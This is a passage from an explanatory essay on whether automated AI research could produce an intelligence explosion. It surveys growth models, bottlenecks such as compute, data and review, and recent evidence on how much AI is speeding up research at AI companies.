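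With an exponent of 0.9, just below the threshold, A still grows 1,000-fold in 14 years, as the last row shows. Such loops are often said to "fizzle out", which can be misleading. An exponent of 1.1 is technically explosive, but the second doubling takes 11.2 months instead of 12, so for the first few years the growth would be hard to tell from ordinary exponential growth.

These dates depend on more than the returns to research. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the returns are 2, the same as for 0.8 and 0.4, but the exponent is only 1.2. With the same 12-month first doubling, A would become infinite after 7.7 years rather than 4.1. The dates also depend on the starting pace. Chan and colleagues work through a series in which each doubling also takes 0.76 times as long as the last, but the first takes only 4.5 months, so nine doublings take about 17 months.

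### Solomonoff's four years

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built a model of this kind around the falling price of computing. The world's computer scientists were halving that price about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price would halve in two years.

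Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose that AI takes over all the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computing speed then makes the digital researchers twice as fast, so they need only half as long for the next doubling. If the first takes 2 years, the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum never passes 4, because each new term covers only half of the remaining distance. This case corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0 in Jones's equation, which makes the exponent 2. These values mean that researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. Neither condition holds for chips, which have needed more and more researchers to keep improving, so the four-year figure is only an illustration.

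Solomonoff's own equations were a little more careful, because they included money:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The constant 0.173 gives the four-year halving of costs when c stays at 1. As x rises, the same budget buys more researchers, who make x rise faster. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date. This takes less than 5 years if a year's spending at the starting prices would buy AI equal to the entire human field. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21 or 22, only about five times as long as with the full budget.

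Solomonoff didn't expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations have stopped being valid, and guessed that the community would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. Ord likewise doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. The claim is only that such a curve might fit some part of the real path better than an exponential does. That part could be brief and still cover an enormous range of capability.

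### Why singular growth needs ever-shorter turns

All of these equations treat feedback as continuous, as though each tiny improvement sped up research at once. But someone, or some AI, has to design, train and test a new system before it can help to build the next. The generation time is the time one full turn of this loop takes. Ord compares the loop to a microphone placed 30 metres from its speaker. The sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because it has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up again. People barely notice steps that short, but in AI development a step can last months or years.

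When improvement comes in steps, each turn of the loop adds a finite amount to A, possibly a huge one. For A to reach infinity by a given date, the loop would have to complete infinitely many turns before then. That is impossible if every turn takes at least some minimum time, even a second.

Ord proves that singular growth requires two things:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many turns.
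2. The gains in A add up to an infinite total.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Turns can shrink towards zero without meeting it. Turns of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on meet it because they add up to 2 years, but turns of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on do not, because their sum eventually passes any number. The second condition is very easy to meet, since adding 1 to A on every turn is enough.

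Exceeding one condition can't make up for missing the other. If the nth turn takes 1/n of a year, there is no singularity even if each turn multiplies A by 2^A, which soon makes A too large to write down. If the nth turn is very slightly shorter, at 1/n^1.01 of a year, A reaches infinity at a finite date even if that turn adds only 1/n to it. Singular growth therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the turns get shorter rather than on how much each one achieves.

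In the worked example, with an exponent of 1.4 and A doubling on each turn of the loop, the turns last 12 months, 9.1, 6.9, 5.2 and so on. Suppose no turn can take less than a month, perhaps because training and testing a new model can't go any faster. This limit doesn't affect the first nine turns, which all take longer than a month. Together they last about 45 months, and A grows 512-fold. The tenth turn would have taken slightly less than a month, so it and every later turn take exactly a month.

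Without the floor, A would become infinite about four months later. With it, A doubles only four more times in those four months, to about 8,000 times its starting value. It then keeps doubling every month, which is ordinary exponential growth of roughly 4,000-fold a year.

Super-exponential growth doesn't need shorter turns. Suppose that every turn takes one month, and that the first doubles A, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, and after a year A is about 3 × 10^23 times its starting value, but it remains finite on that date and every later one. The doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one month, so a shrinking doubling time isn't a sign of singular growth. Liu and colleagues also note that larger gains in one generation need not shorten the next.

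Even in continuous models, growth can be super-exponential without being singular. If dA/dt is some function f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the total of 1/f(A) over all the values it passes through:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A's starting value to infinity

This total is finite when f(A) is A^1.001 but infinite when f(A) is A log A, although in the second case the growth rate still rises without limit. Ord suggests that the second case might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, because there are more ideas to share. Total progress could then be proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Only a narrow range of functions behaves this way, and a small amount of duplicated effort would be enough to move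 progress outside it. The argument from generation time is much stronger because it applies to any loop in which each turn takes some minimum time.

### The expected phases

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. The loops that could contribute to self-improvement take anywhere from seconds, for a change to a scaffold, to decades, for a new way of printing chips. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the system, so on their own they would probably soon run out of useful changes. If the turns do have a minimum length, and if each one multiplies A by about the same factor, an intelligence explosion would go through four phases:

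- **Phase 0:** People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more and more of the work, and the turns get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
- **Phase 2:** The turns can't get any shorter. Growth settles into an exponential at machine speed.
- **Phase 3:** Improvements run out, and A levels off at some ceiling.

The example with the one-month floor goes through phases 1 and 2 but has no phase 3, because nothing in it limits A. The ceiling in phase 3 could be lower than perfect intelligence. Progress could stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks allow, or earlier if some important kind of training data is missing. The shape of phase 2 also depends on the assumption that each turn multiplies A. If each turn added a fixed amount instead, growth would eventually become linear.

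Even if growth is not singular, it could still be fast enough to be dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which excludes even a 4,000-fold gain every year. Such a gain would qualify under the broader definition of years of progress in months or less. Ord argues that even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of human-paced progress and many of the same dangers.

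### Why early data can't settle the question

The examples with and without a floor are identical for the first 45 months, so no measurement of A in that period, however precise, could tell them apart. Whether growth is singular depends on what happens at all later values of A, and finite data covers only some of those values.

Rising growth rates don't prove that a quantity will become infinite on some date, either. Suppose that some measure of AI, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If the pattern continued, as Ord points out, A would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. A modeller who relied on the standard equation would still calculate a date for infinity, because any super-exponential growth in that equation is singular.

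When a feedback loop is near the threshold, measurement errors also make it hard to tell which side it is on. With exponents of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the second doubling takes 12.9, 12 and 11.2 months respectively. Telling these apart would require timing a doubling of AI capability to within a few weeks, which is far more precise than current benchmarks allow.

The exponent can also change. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which progress feeds on itself for a while and then stalls. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half the compute, and AI might be good at improving only one of them. As that process needs less compute, overall efficiency rises quickly at first. But even if it needed none, the other process would still use as much as before, so overall efficiency could never more than double. Someone who measured the loop early on would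 correctly find it accelerating, but would be wrong to expect that to continue.

Whether growth looks super-exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same history is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether growth is singular depends less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

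A few measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, while the share of correct answers reaches 100%. Time horizons, which rate an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, are somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of task, but the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

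Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence that an explosion is under way and one below 1 as some evidence against it. It would help more to know whether the exponent is rising, and how far and how fast the generation time can fall.

### Efficiency against capability

The standard model treats all research labour as interchangeable. It therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and builds a model in which many weak researchers can't replace a strong one.

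The model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and people have to do the rest. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. (Better code for the same amount of compute counts as efficiency here, although most people would call it capability.) Both depend on A, which in this model is the general level of AI technology. The amount of compute and the number of people stay fixed. Progress then keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

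λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The symbol σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. When σ is 0, extra work elsewhere doesn't help at all, and research moves only as fast as its most neglected task. The capability condition is new, but when η is 1 the efficiency condition is the same as the standard model's, λ > β.

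Suppose that efficiency soars but people still have to do 10% of the tasks. All the human researchers move to those tasks, so each task gets ten times as much attention as before. Even with unlimited AI labour for everything else, total research output can rise at most tenfold if σ is 0, and at most 100-fold if σ is 0.5. Only greater capability can raise these limits.

Greater capability without greater efficiency doesn't cause runaway growth either, but for a different reason. AI can do more of the tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the AI workforce stays the same size and is spread more thinly. This is Jones's model with a fixed number of researchers, in which progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

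The slower of the two kinds of improvement therefore limits the whole loop. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a returns ratio that must exceed 1, and uses recent trends to estimate ratios of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, though both estimates are very uncertain. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that draw the inputs from plausible ranges. That figure depends on the ranges, which Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, so it should not be read as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because its ratio is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

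Some of the model's omissions are serious. It includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments can't slow research. People also always keep some share of the tasks, which makes the model unsuitable for the fully automated research that some forecasters expect within a few years. And because feedback in the model is continuous, any sustained acceleration reaches infinity at a finite date. By Ord's argument, a minimum generation time would remove the infinity, but not necessarily the acceleration before it.

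### Delay as a question of stability

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the loop as an engineer might treat a feedback circuit. Suppose that a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise be. The question is whether that lead fades or grows as it passes through successive rounds of development. The answer depends on a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is how many people each infected person goes on to infect:

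R_AI = χa / σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much a more capable AI would raise the productivity of later research if there were no obstacles. A fraction χ of that gain reaches a successor system. This fraction might be low if AI produces good ideas faster than people can review them, or if its code often fails testing. Further progress gets harder at a rate σ, which is unrelated to Tadepalli's σ.

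The lead fades if R_AI is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. When research moves quickly compared with the length of a development cycle, each cycle multiplies the lead by R_AI. A 10% lead becomes 8% and then 6.4% if R_AI is 0.8, or 12% and then 14.4% if it is 1.2.

If there is no delay and the strength of the feedback stays constant, χa corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R_AI equals the returns to research and the threshold is the familiar one. The model also covers the effect of delay. A longer delay doesn't move the threshold, but it limits how fast a lead can grow. More chips or staff can't push growth beyond a factor of R_AI per cycle. With an R_AI of 1.2 and a half-year cycle, growth is at most 44% a year. A higher R_AI or a shorter cycle would raise that limit.

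At least in the simplest version of the model, more chips and staff don't move the threshold either, because they speed up the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas by the same factor. So very rapid progress doesn't show that R_AI is above 1, and a laboratory that has just crossed the threshold could look ordinary. Burtsev therefore thinks a benchmark trend is a poor way to detect the change. It would be better to measure whether each gain in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next one.

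Burtsev's simulations start from a case without feedback, in which AI broadly matches human abilities after 24 years and reaches superintelligence after 96. Adding weak feedback, with R_AI below 1 throughout, makes superintelligence arrive about 22 years sooner. With somewhat stronger feedback, R_AI rises modestly above 1 and falls back below it well before AI reaches the human level. Superintelligence still arrives after about 25 years, because the gains made while R_AI was above 1 persist.

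The dates mean little because Burtsev chose illustrative values for the strength of the feedback and the difficulty of further research. R_AI also falls back below 1 because the simulations assume a fixed frontier at which progress becomes infinitely hard, and a new approach to AI could move that frontier. But the simulations show that staying below the threshold would not make the feedback harmless, and that a short period above it could have lasting effects.

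A group of laboratories can cross the threshold even if none of them would cross it alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an R_AI of 0.7, too low for either to sustain a growing lead by itself, and each also adds 0.4 times its own lead to the other's through published papers, shared software and departing staff. If both get ahead by 10%, after one cycle each has 7% from its own work and 4% from the other's, which makes 11%. Together they are above the threshold, although an audit of either laboratory's internal loop would put it safely below.

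## What could keep the loop from running away

### Ideas that get harder to find

The growth equations don't show which side of the threshold real AI research is on. That depends first on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. In older fields, improvements have become much harder to find. Chan and colleagues point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate.

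AI software may be different. If its returns to research are above 1, and AI does all the research, the growing AI workforce more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of people who had published papers in each subfield, and progress by the fall in the compute needed for training. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one subfield is clearly above 1.

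If the central estimates still held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. But this calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, and duplicated effort should keep λ at or below 1. Perhaps AI researchers benefit enough from each other's ideas to outweigh the duplication. A simpler explanation is that the number of published authors grew more slowly than the real workforce, in which case the true returns are lower.

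Cunningham and colleagues use a rougher method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which makes the returns exactly 1. The result is sensitive to the estimate of software progress. One estimate is tenfold a year across every stage of development, which would raise the returns to 2.1. Another is only 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the frontier, which would lower them to 0.8.

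All these figures are probably too high because they come from years when compute was growing very fast. Some software improvements help mainly in large models, so part of the gain attributed to software is due to more compute. On the other hand, most estimates leave out better scaffolds and improvements made after pretraining. They also assume that many weak researchers can replace a strong one, which Tadepalli rejects. It is hard to say which omissions matter more, and with a central estimate of 1.2, a small error could change the conclusion.

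AI may also use up the easy improvements unusually fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest jumps when it arrives and then slows. Some improvements also have a fixed ceiling. A routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

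The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research has enough easy discoveries left to allow a lot of progress. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes Patel's argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI now excels at, where persistence and ideas from neighbouring fields produce many results. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. This is good evidence that AI can find a great deal that people have missed. But a computer can check a mathematical proof with little computation, while testing an idea about AI often means training a model.

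### Experiments that need compute

Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Suppose a company's research output depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, and AI multiplies the labour by 100 while the chips stay the same.

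| How well labour replaces compute | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | No change | No change |
| Poorly | 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| Moderately | 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| Well | 2 | 30 times | No limit |

The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and even unlimited labour runs into a ceiling. The figures come from a standard formula in economics:

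output = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

L is labour and E is compute for experiments, and both start at 1. (For elasticities of 0 and 1, the table uses the values that the formula approaches.)

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. The price of compute falls quickly and researchers' wages do not, so a company's response indicates how readily it replaces researchers with compute. The two versions of their model gave conflicting results: labour and compute are substitutes in one, but complements in the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier models.

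The same spending records can imply either a large increase in experiments or none, depending on how much compute a useful experiment needs. Suppose a company's total compute and the compute for its largest training run both grow 16-fold. If small experiments of a fixed size are informative enough, the company can now run 16 times as many. If each experiment has to use, say, 1% as much compute as the largest run, the company can run no more than before.

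More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem in the second case. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let the company train a better frontier model with the same compute, and the next experiments have to be scaled up to match that model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. That shows that experiments are valuable, but it doesn't show that they are irreplaceable.

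The best reply is that researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and AI could get better at this. In Karpathy's test, a modest example, improvements found on a 12-layer model also worked on a 24-layer one. AI researchers could also look for approaches that need fewer experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems fair.

A shortage of compute could also make the discoveries themselves less useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

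capability = min(A, T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further does nothing until the company gets more chips. Algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, which is some evidence for a milder version of this limit. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected more compute every year. If the chip supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

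A company could settle much of this with an experiment that randomly gives some teams more labour and others more compute, then compares their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives, such as using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Steps that AI doesn't speed up

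If AI makes 90% of a job instant and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole job gets only ten times faster. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the steps that get faster, and s is how many times faster they become. If AI makes the 90% ten times faster instead of instant, the whole job becomes only 5.3 times faster.

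AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. But changes still have to be reviewed before they become part of the company's software. Suppose that in 2024 writing a change took 80% of an engineer's time and reviewing it took 20%. If AI made the writing instant and review took as long as before, the whole process would be at most five times faster.

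Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so each merged line took about an eighth as much of their time. If review took a fifth of their time in 2024, it must have become faster too. AI could be doing some of the checking, or people could be reading less closely. Either would ease the bottleneck, but the engineers might understand less of what they approve.

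More code isn't the same as more research. In the *Notes* of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold figure implies coding agents give individual researchers a gain of more than twofold. Some of the remaining limits are outside programming. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives taste, creativity and bureaucracy as examples of what might be left when AI has automated 95% of the process. By Amdahl's law, the last 5% would limit the speedup to 20-fold.

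Training runs are another slow step because they can take three months or more, and adding AI researchers doesn't automatically shorten them. Developers can train more efficiently, or train an existing model further instead of starting again, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time these methods can save.

Amdahl's law sets a fixed ceiling on the speedup only if the list of slow steps is fixed. If AI automates 90% of the work, then 95%, then 97.5%, the ceiling rises from 10-fold to 20-fold to 40-fold. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and co-authors in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can overcome such bottlenecks. The model shows that this is possible in principle, but there are no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people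 can complete in hours or days.

AI could also find a way to do research that avoids the slow steps. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to India's pharmaceutical industry, which got around Western research bottlenecks in the 1990s by inventing far cheaper ways to make drugs. Even that took years of trials and regulatory work. AI research needs fewer outside approvals than drug manufacture, so the delay could be much shorter.

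### Feedback from the world

Some critics doubt that a data centre full of AI researchers could become generally intelligent, however fast it worked. The AI researcher François Chollet made an early version of this case in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". According to the summary quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argued that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, human intelligence is mostly stored outside the brain, and the environment limits it.

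Part of Chollet's argument has held up poorly. Civilisation stores much of its knowledge, the external part of human intelligence, in writing, and companies were able to train language models on that writing. Models without bodies now write most of the code at the companies that build them and solve famous problems in mathematics. But Chollet's point about the environment has a more persuasive modern version.

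Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed's argument goes roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: An AI gets good at most tasks only by practising them.
- Premise 2: For most tasks, AI companies don't have the data that such practice requires.
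- Premise 3: Better learning methods and simulations can't replace the missing data.
- Conclusion: Outside fields such as coding, superhuman ability will have to wait until companies use AI widely in the real economy.

For the second premise, Reed distinguishes between a record of a task and writing about it. Program code is a record of programming, so a model that learns to predict code learns to program. No comparable archive exists for closing a funding round or negotiating with an armed group, so learning more from each example doesn't help there. Reed thinks training a language model for such tasks is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

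The third premise rests partly on an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. No one can know what customers want or what rivals will do until they act, so even a very intelligent simulator couldn't predict it. An isolated group of AI researchers would therefore improve its scores on its own tests without knowing whether the new model was better at running a company.

Benchmarks do overstate real ability, even in coding. METR found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The other half were good enough to merge, so the tests do measure real ability, but poorly. Reed also points to how companies teach models new skills. Mechanize, which builds practice tasks for AI, says each task takes an engineer a week to build and is meant to fix a single failure in a model. If models gain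 abilities one at a time, automating AI research won't suddenly supply all the rest. This evidence is weaker, because AI could also automate the building of practice tasks.

This argument applies much less to the loop itself. AI research is mostly digital, and an agent can quickly find out whether a change makes training cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, coding and mathematics but only slowly better at messier work. Narrow progress could still be too fast for the people responsible for it to keep up. It might also lead to broader progress if AI researchers found a way for models to learn quickly from a few real experiences after release.

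Reed replies that isolated researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on a variety of real problems. This seems too strong, since they could use games, programming languages or old scientific data that the model had never seen. But such tests would leave out a lot of what matters in politics and business. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030.

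A shortage of data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have avoided this limit by using practice problems whose answers can be checked. It is unclear how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher who thinks data account for most of what people call algorithmic progress, and a study that attributes most of it to methods that get more out of the same data. If the researcher is right, the returns to research on algorithms alone are lower than usually estimated.

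### Chips, power and money

A software intelligence explosion happens with a fixed stock of chips, so a failure to build more data centres couldn't prevent one by itself. Existing chips could support a very large AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for uncertainty.

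This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all the compute it has for running models, leaving none for customers. Even a hundredth of the central estimate would be 200,000 researchers, far more than any AI company employs. The harder problem would be finding enough compute for their experiments.

Chips and money matter more before full automation, while progress still depends on rapid growth in both. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the revenue of leading AI companies about threefold. Investors have paid for much of the difference between revenue and spending. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company that buys compute for tenfold growth goes bankrupt if it gets only fivefold growth. Growth also faces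 physical and political limits. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

More capable AI could relax these limits by earning more. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and can do an office worker's job. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would pay for many more chips. This second feedback loop doesn't need better software, but it is slower, because someone has to build the factories and power stations, and customers have to find uses for all that labour. Their lawyers, regulators and old computer systems could delay it for years.

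### Naam's estimate of the loop's strength

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues against an imminent explosion, estimating that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". Naam also argues that AI still automates only short pieces of research and that each further gain takes exponentially more resources. In a later article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that running many agents in parallel would change this very much.

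For the loop's strength, Naam links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. It measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks, and multiplies three numbers:

loop strength = returns to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency

If the result is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without any more people or chips. The inputs are:

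- **Returns to research:** 1, because efficiency and research effort both triple every year.
- **Response of research to capability:** the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point, which is the least certain input.
- **Response of capability to efficiency:** 6.5 ECI points each time efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. This comes from the historical relation between compute and ECI scores, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more compute.

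The loop can therefore sustain itself if each ECI point adds more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. This gives a loop strength of 0.56, which would have to be 1.8 times as high to reach the threshold, a much smaller shortfall than Naam's.

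The fourfold figure is probably too high, however, because it comes from people's own impressions. It also measures work on engineering tasks, while research as a whole depends on compute as well as labour. Changing one input at a time shows how much the result depends on such choices:

| Input | Loop strength | Increase needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs, with a fourfold productivity gain | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
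| Twofold productivity gain | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 1.4-fold productivity gain | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| Fourfold gain, but efficiency rises tenfold a year | 1.18 | Already above 1 |

The gains of 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range technical workers reported in a METR survey. Naam's conclusion therefore follows if the productivity gain is low enough, but a higher estimate of software progress can reverse it.

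Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the uncertain input from a company's budget. The input equals the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by γ, which measures how much a more capable AI is worth compared with more copies of the same AI. Older research implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so one extra ECI point is worth as much as 16% to 35% more AI researchers.

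No AI company publishes the share of its research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If it were 10%, the loop strength would be between 0.10 and 0.20, so the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to run away, which is Naam's range. At 50%, the strength would be between 0.49 and 0.98, and at 100% between 0.98 and 1.95. On these numbers, the loop is weak mainly because running AI researchers is still a small part of the cost of research. That could change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

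Those who expect an explosion are mostly talking about the later stage. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is about systems that can handle the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished AI. Chan, of the research institute GovAI, and colleagues including Forethought's Tom Davidson agree that the loop has not yet reached the threshold, but they think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

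So Naam could be right about the present loop and Forethought about a fully automated one. The main disagreement is whether AI labour can ever account for nearly all research effort. If experiments always take half the budget, the share spent on running AI researchers can't exceed 50%, and the loop stays just below the threshold even with the higher value of γ. Higher returns to research could still push the loop over the threshold.

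An average over 16 ECI points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points made engineers only 1.5 times as productive, and the last four raised this to four times. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four would have added about 25%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point probably is rising. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" and says the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming. The note's two writers, who also worked on the paper, can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam also accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion.

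One of Naam's supporting claims, that there is no sign of acceleration, already looks doubtful. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved in one year by as much as they previously would have in two. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. This doesn't show that the loop's strength is above 1, since weaker feedback also speeds up research.

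## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

METR's November finding is about how fast the models themselves improved. Most public evidence instead measures the work that goes into them, such as lines of code or hours employees believe they have saved. Companies can collect these figures easily, but a very large gain in one of them can accompany a small gain in AI progress.

### Lines of code

Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. By September it wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public. The amount of code per engineer has grown much faster than Claude's share. Kwa (2026) puts it at 2.5 times the pre-2025 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. The figure for the second quarter is eight times. According to the filing, code per engineer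 in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

Claude's share of the code can't rise much further, and it doesn't measure speed, since an engineer could have Claude write all the code and still take as long as before. OpenAI's 100-fold growth in the share of research compute used for internal coding has a similar weakness, because it measures how much the company uses AI rather than how much the company benefits from it.

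Code per engineer at least measures output, but AI can easily inflate it. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Some of the new code is also for work that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that maps a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. At Anthropic, Claude shipped over 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so Anthropic didn't gain four years of progress.

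Kwa argues that the eightfold figure is informative anyway. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model,

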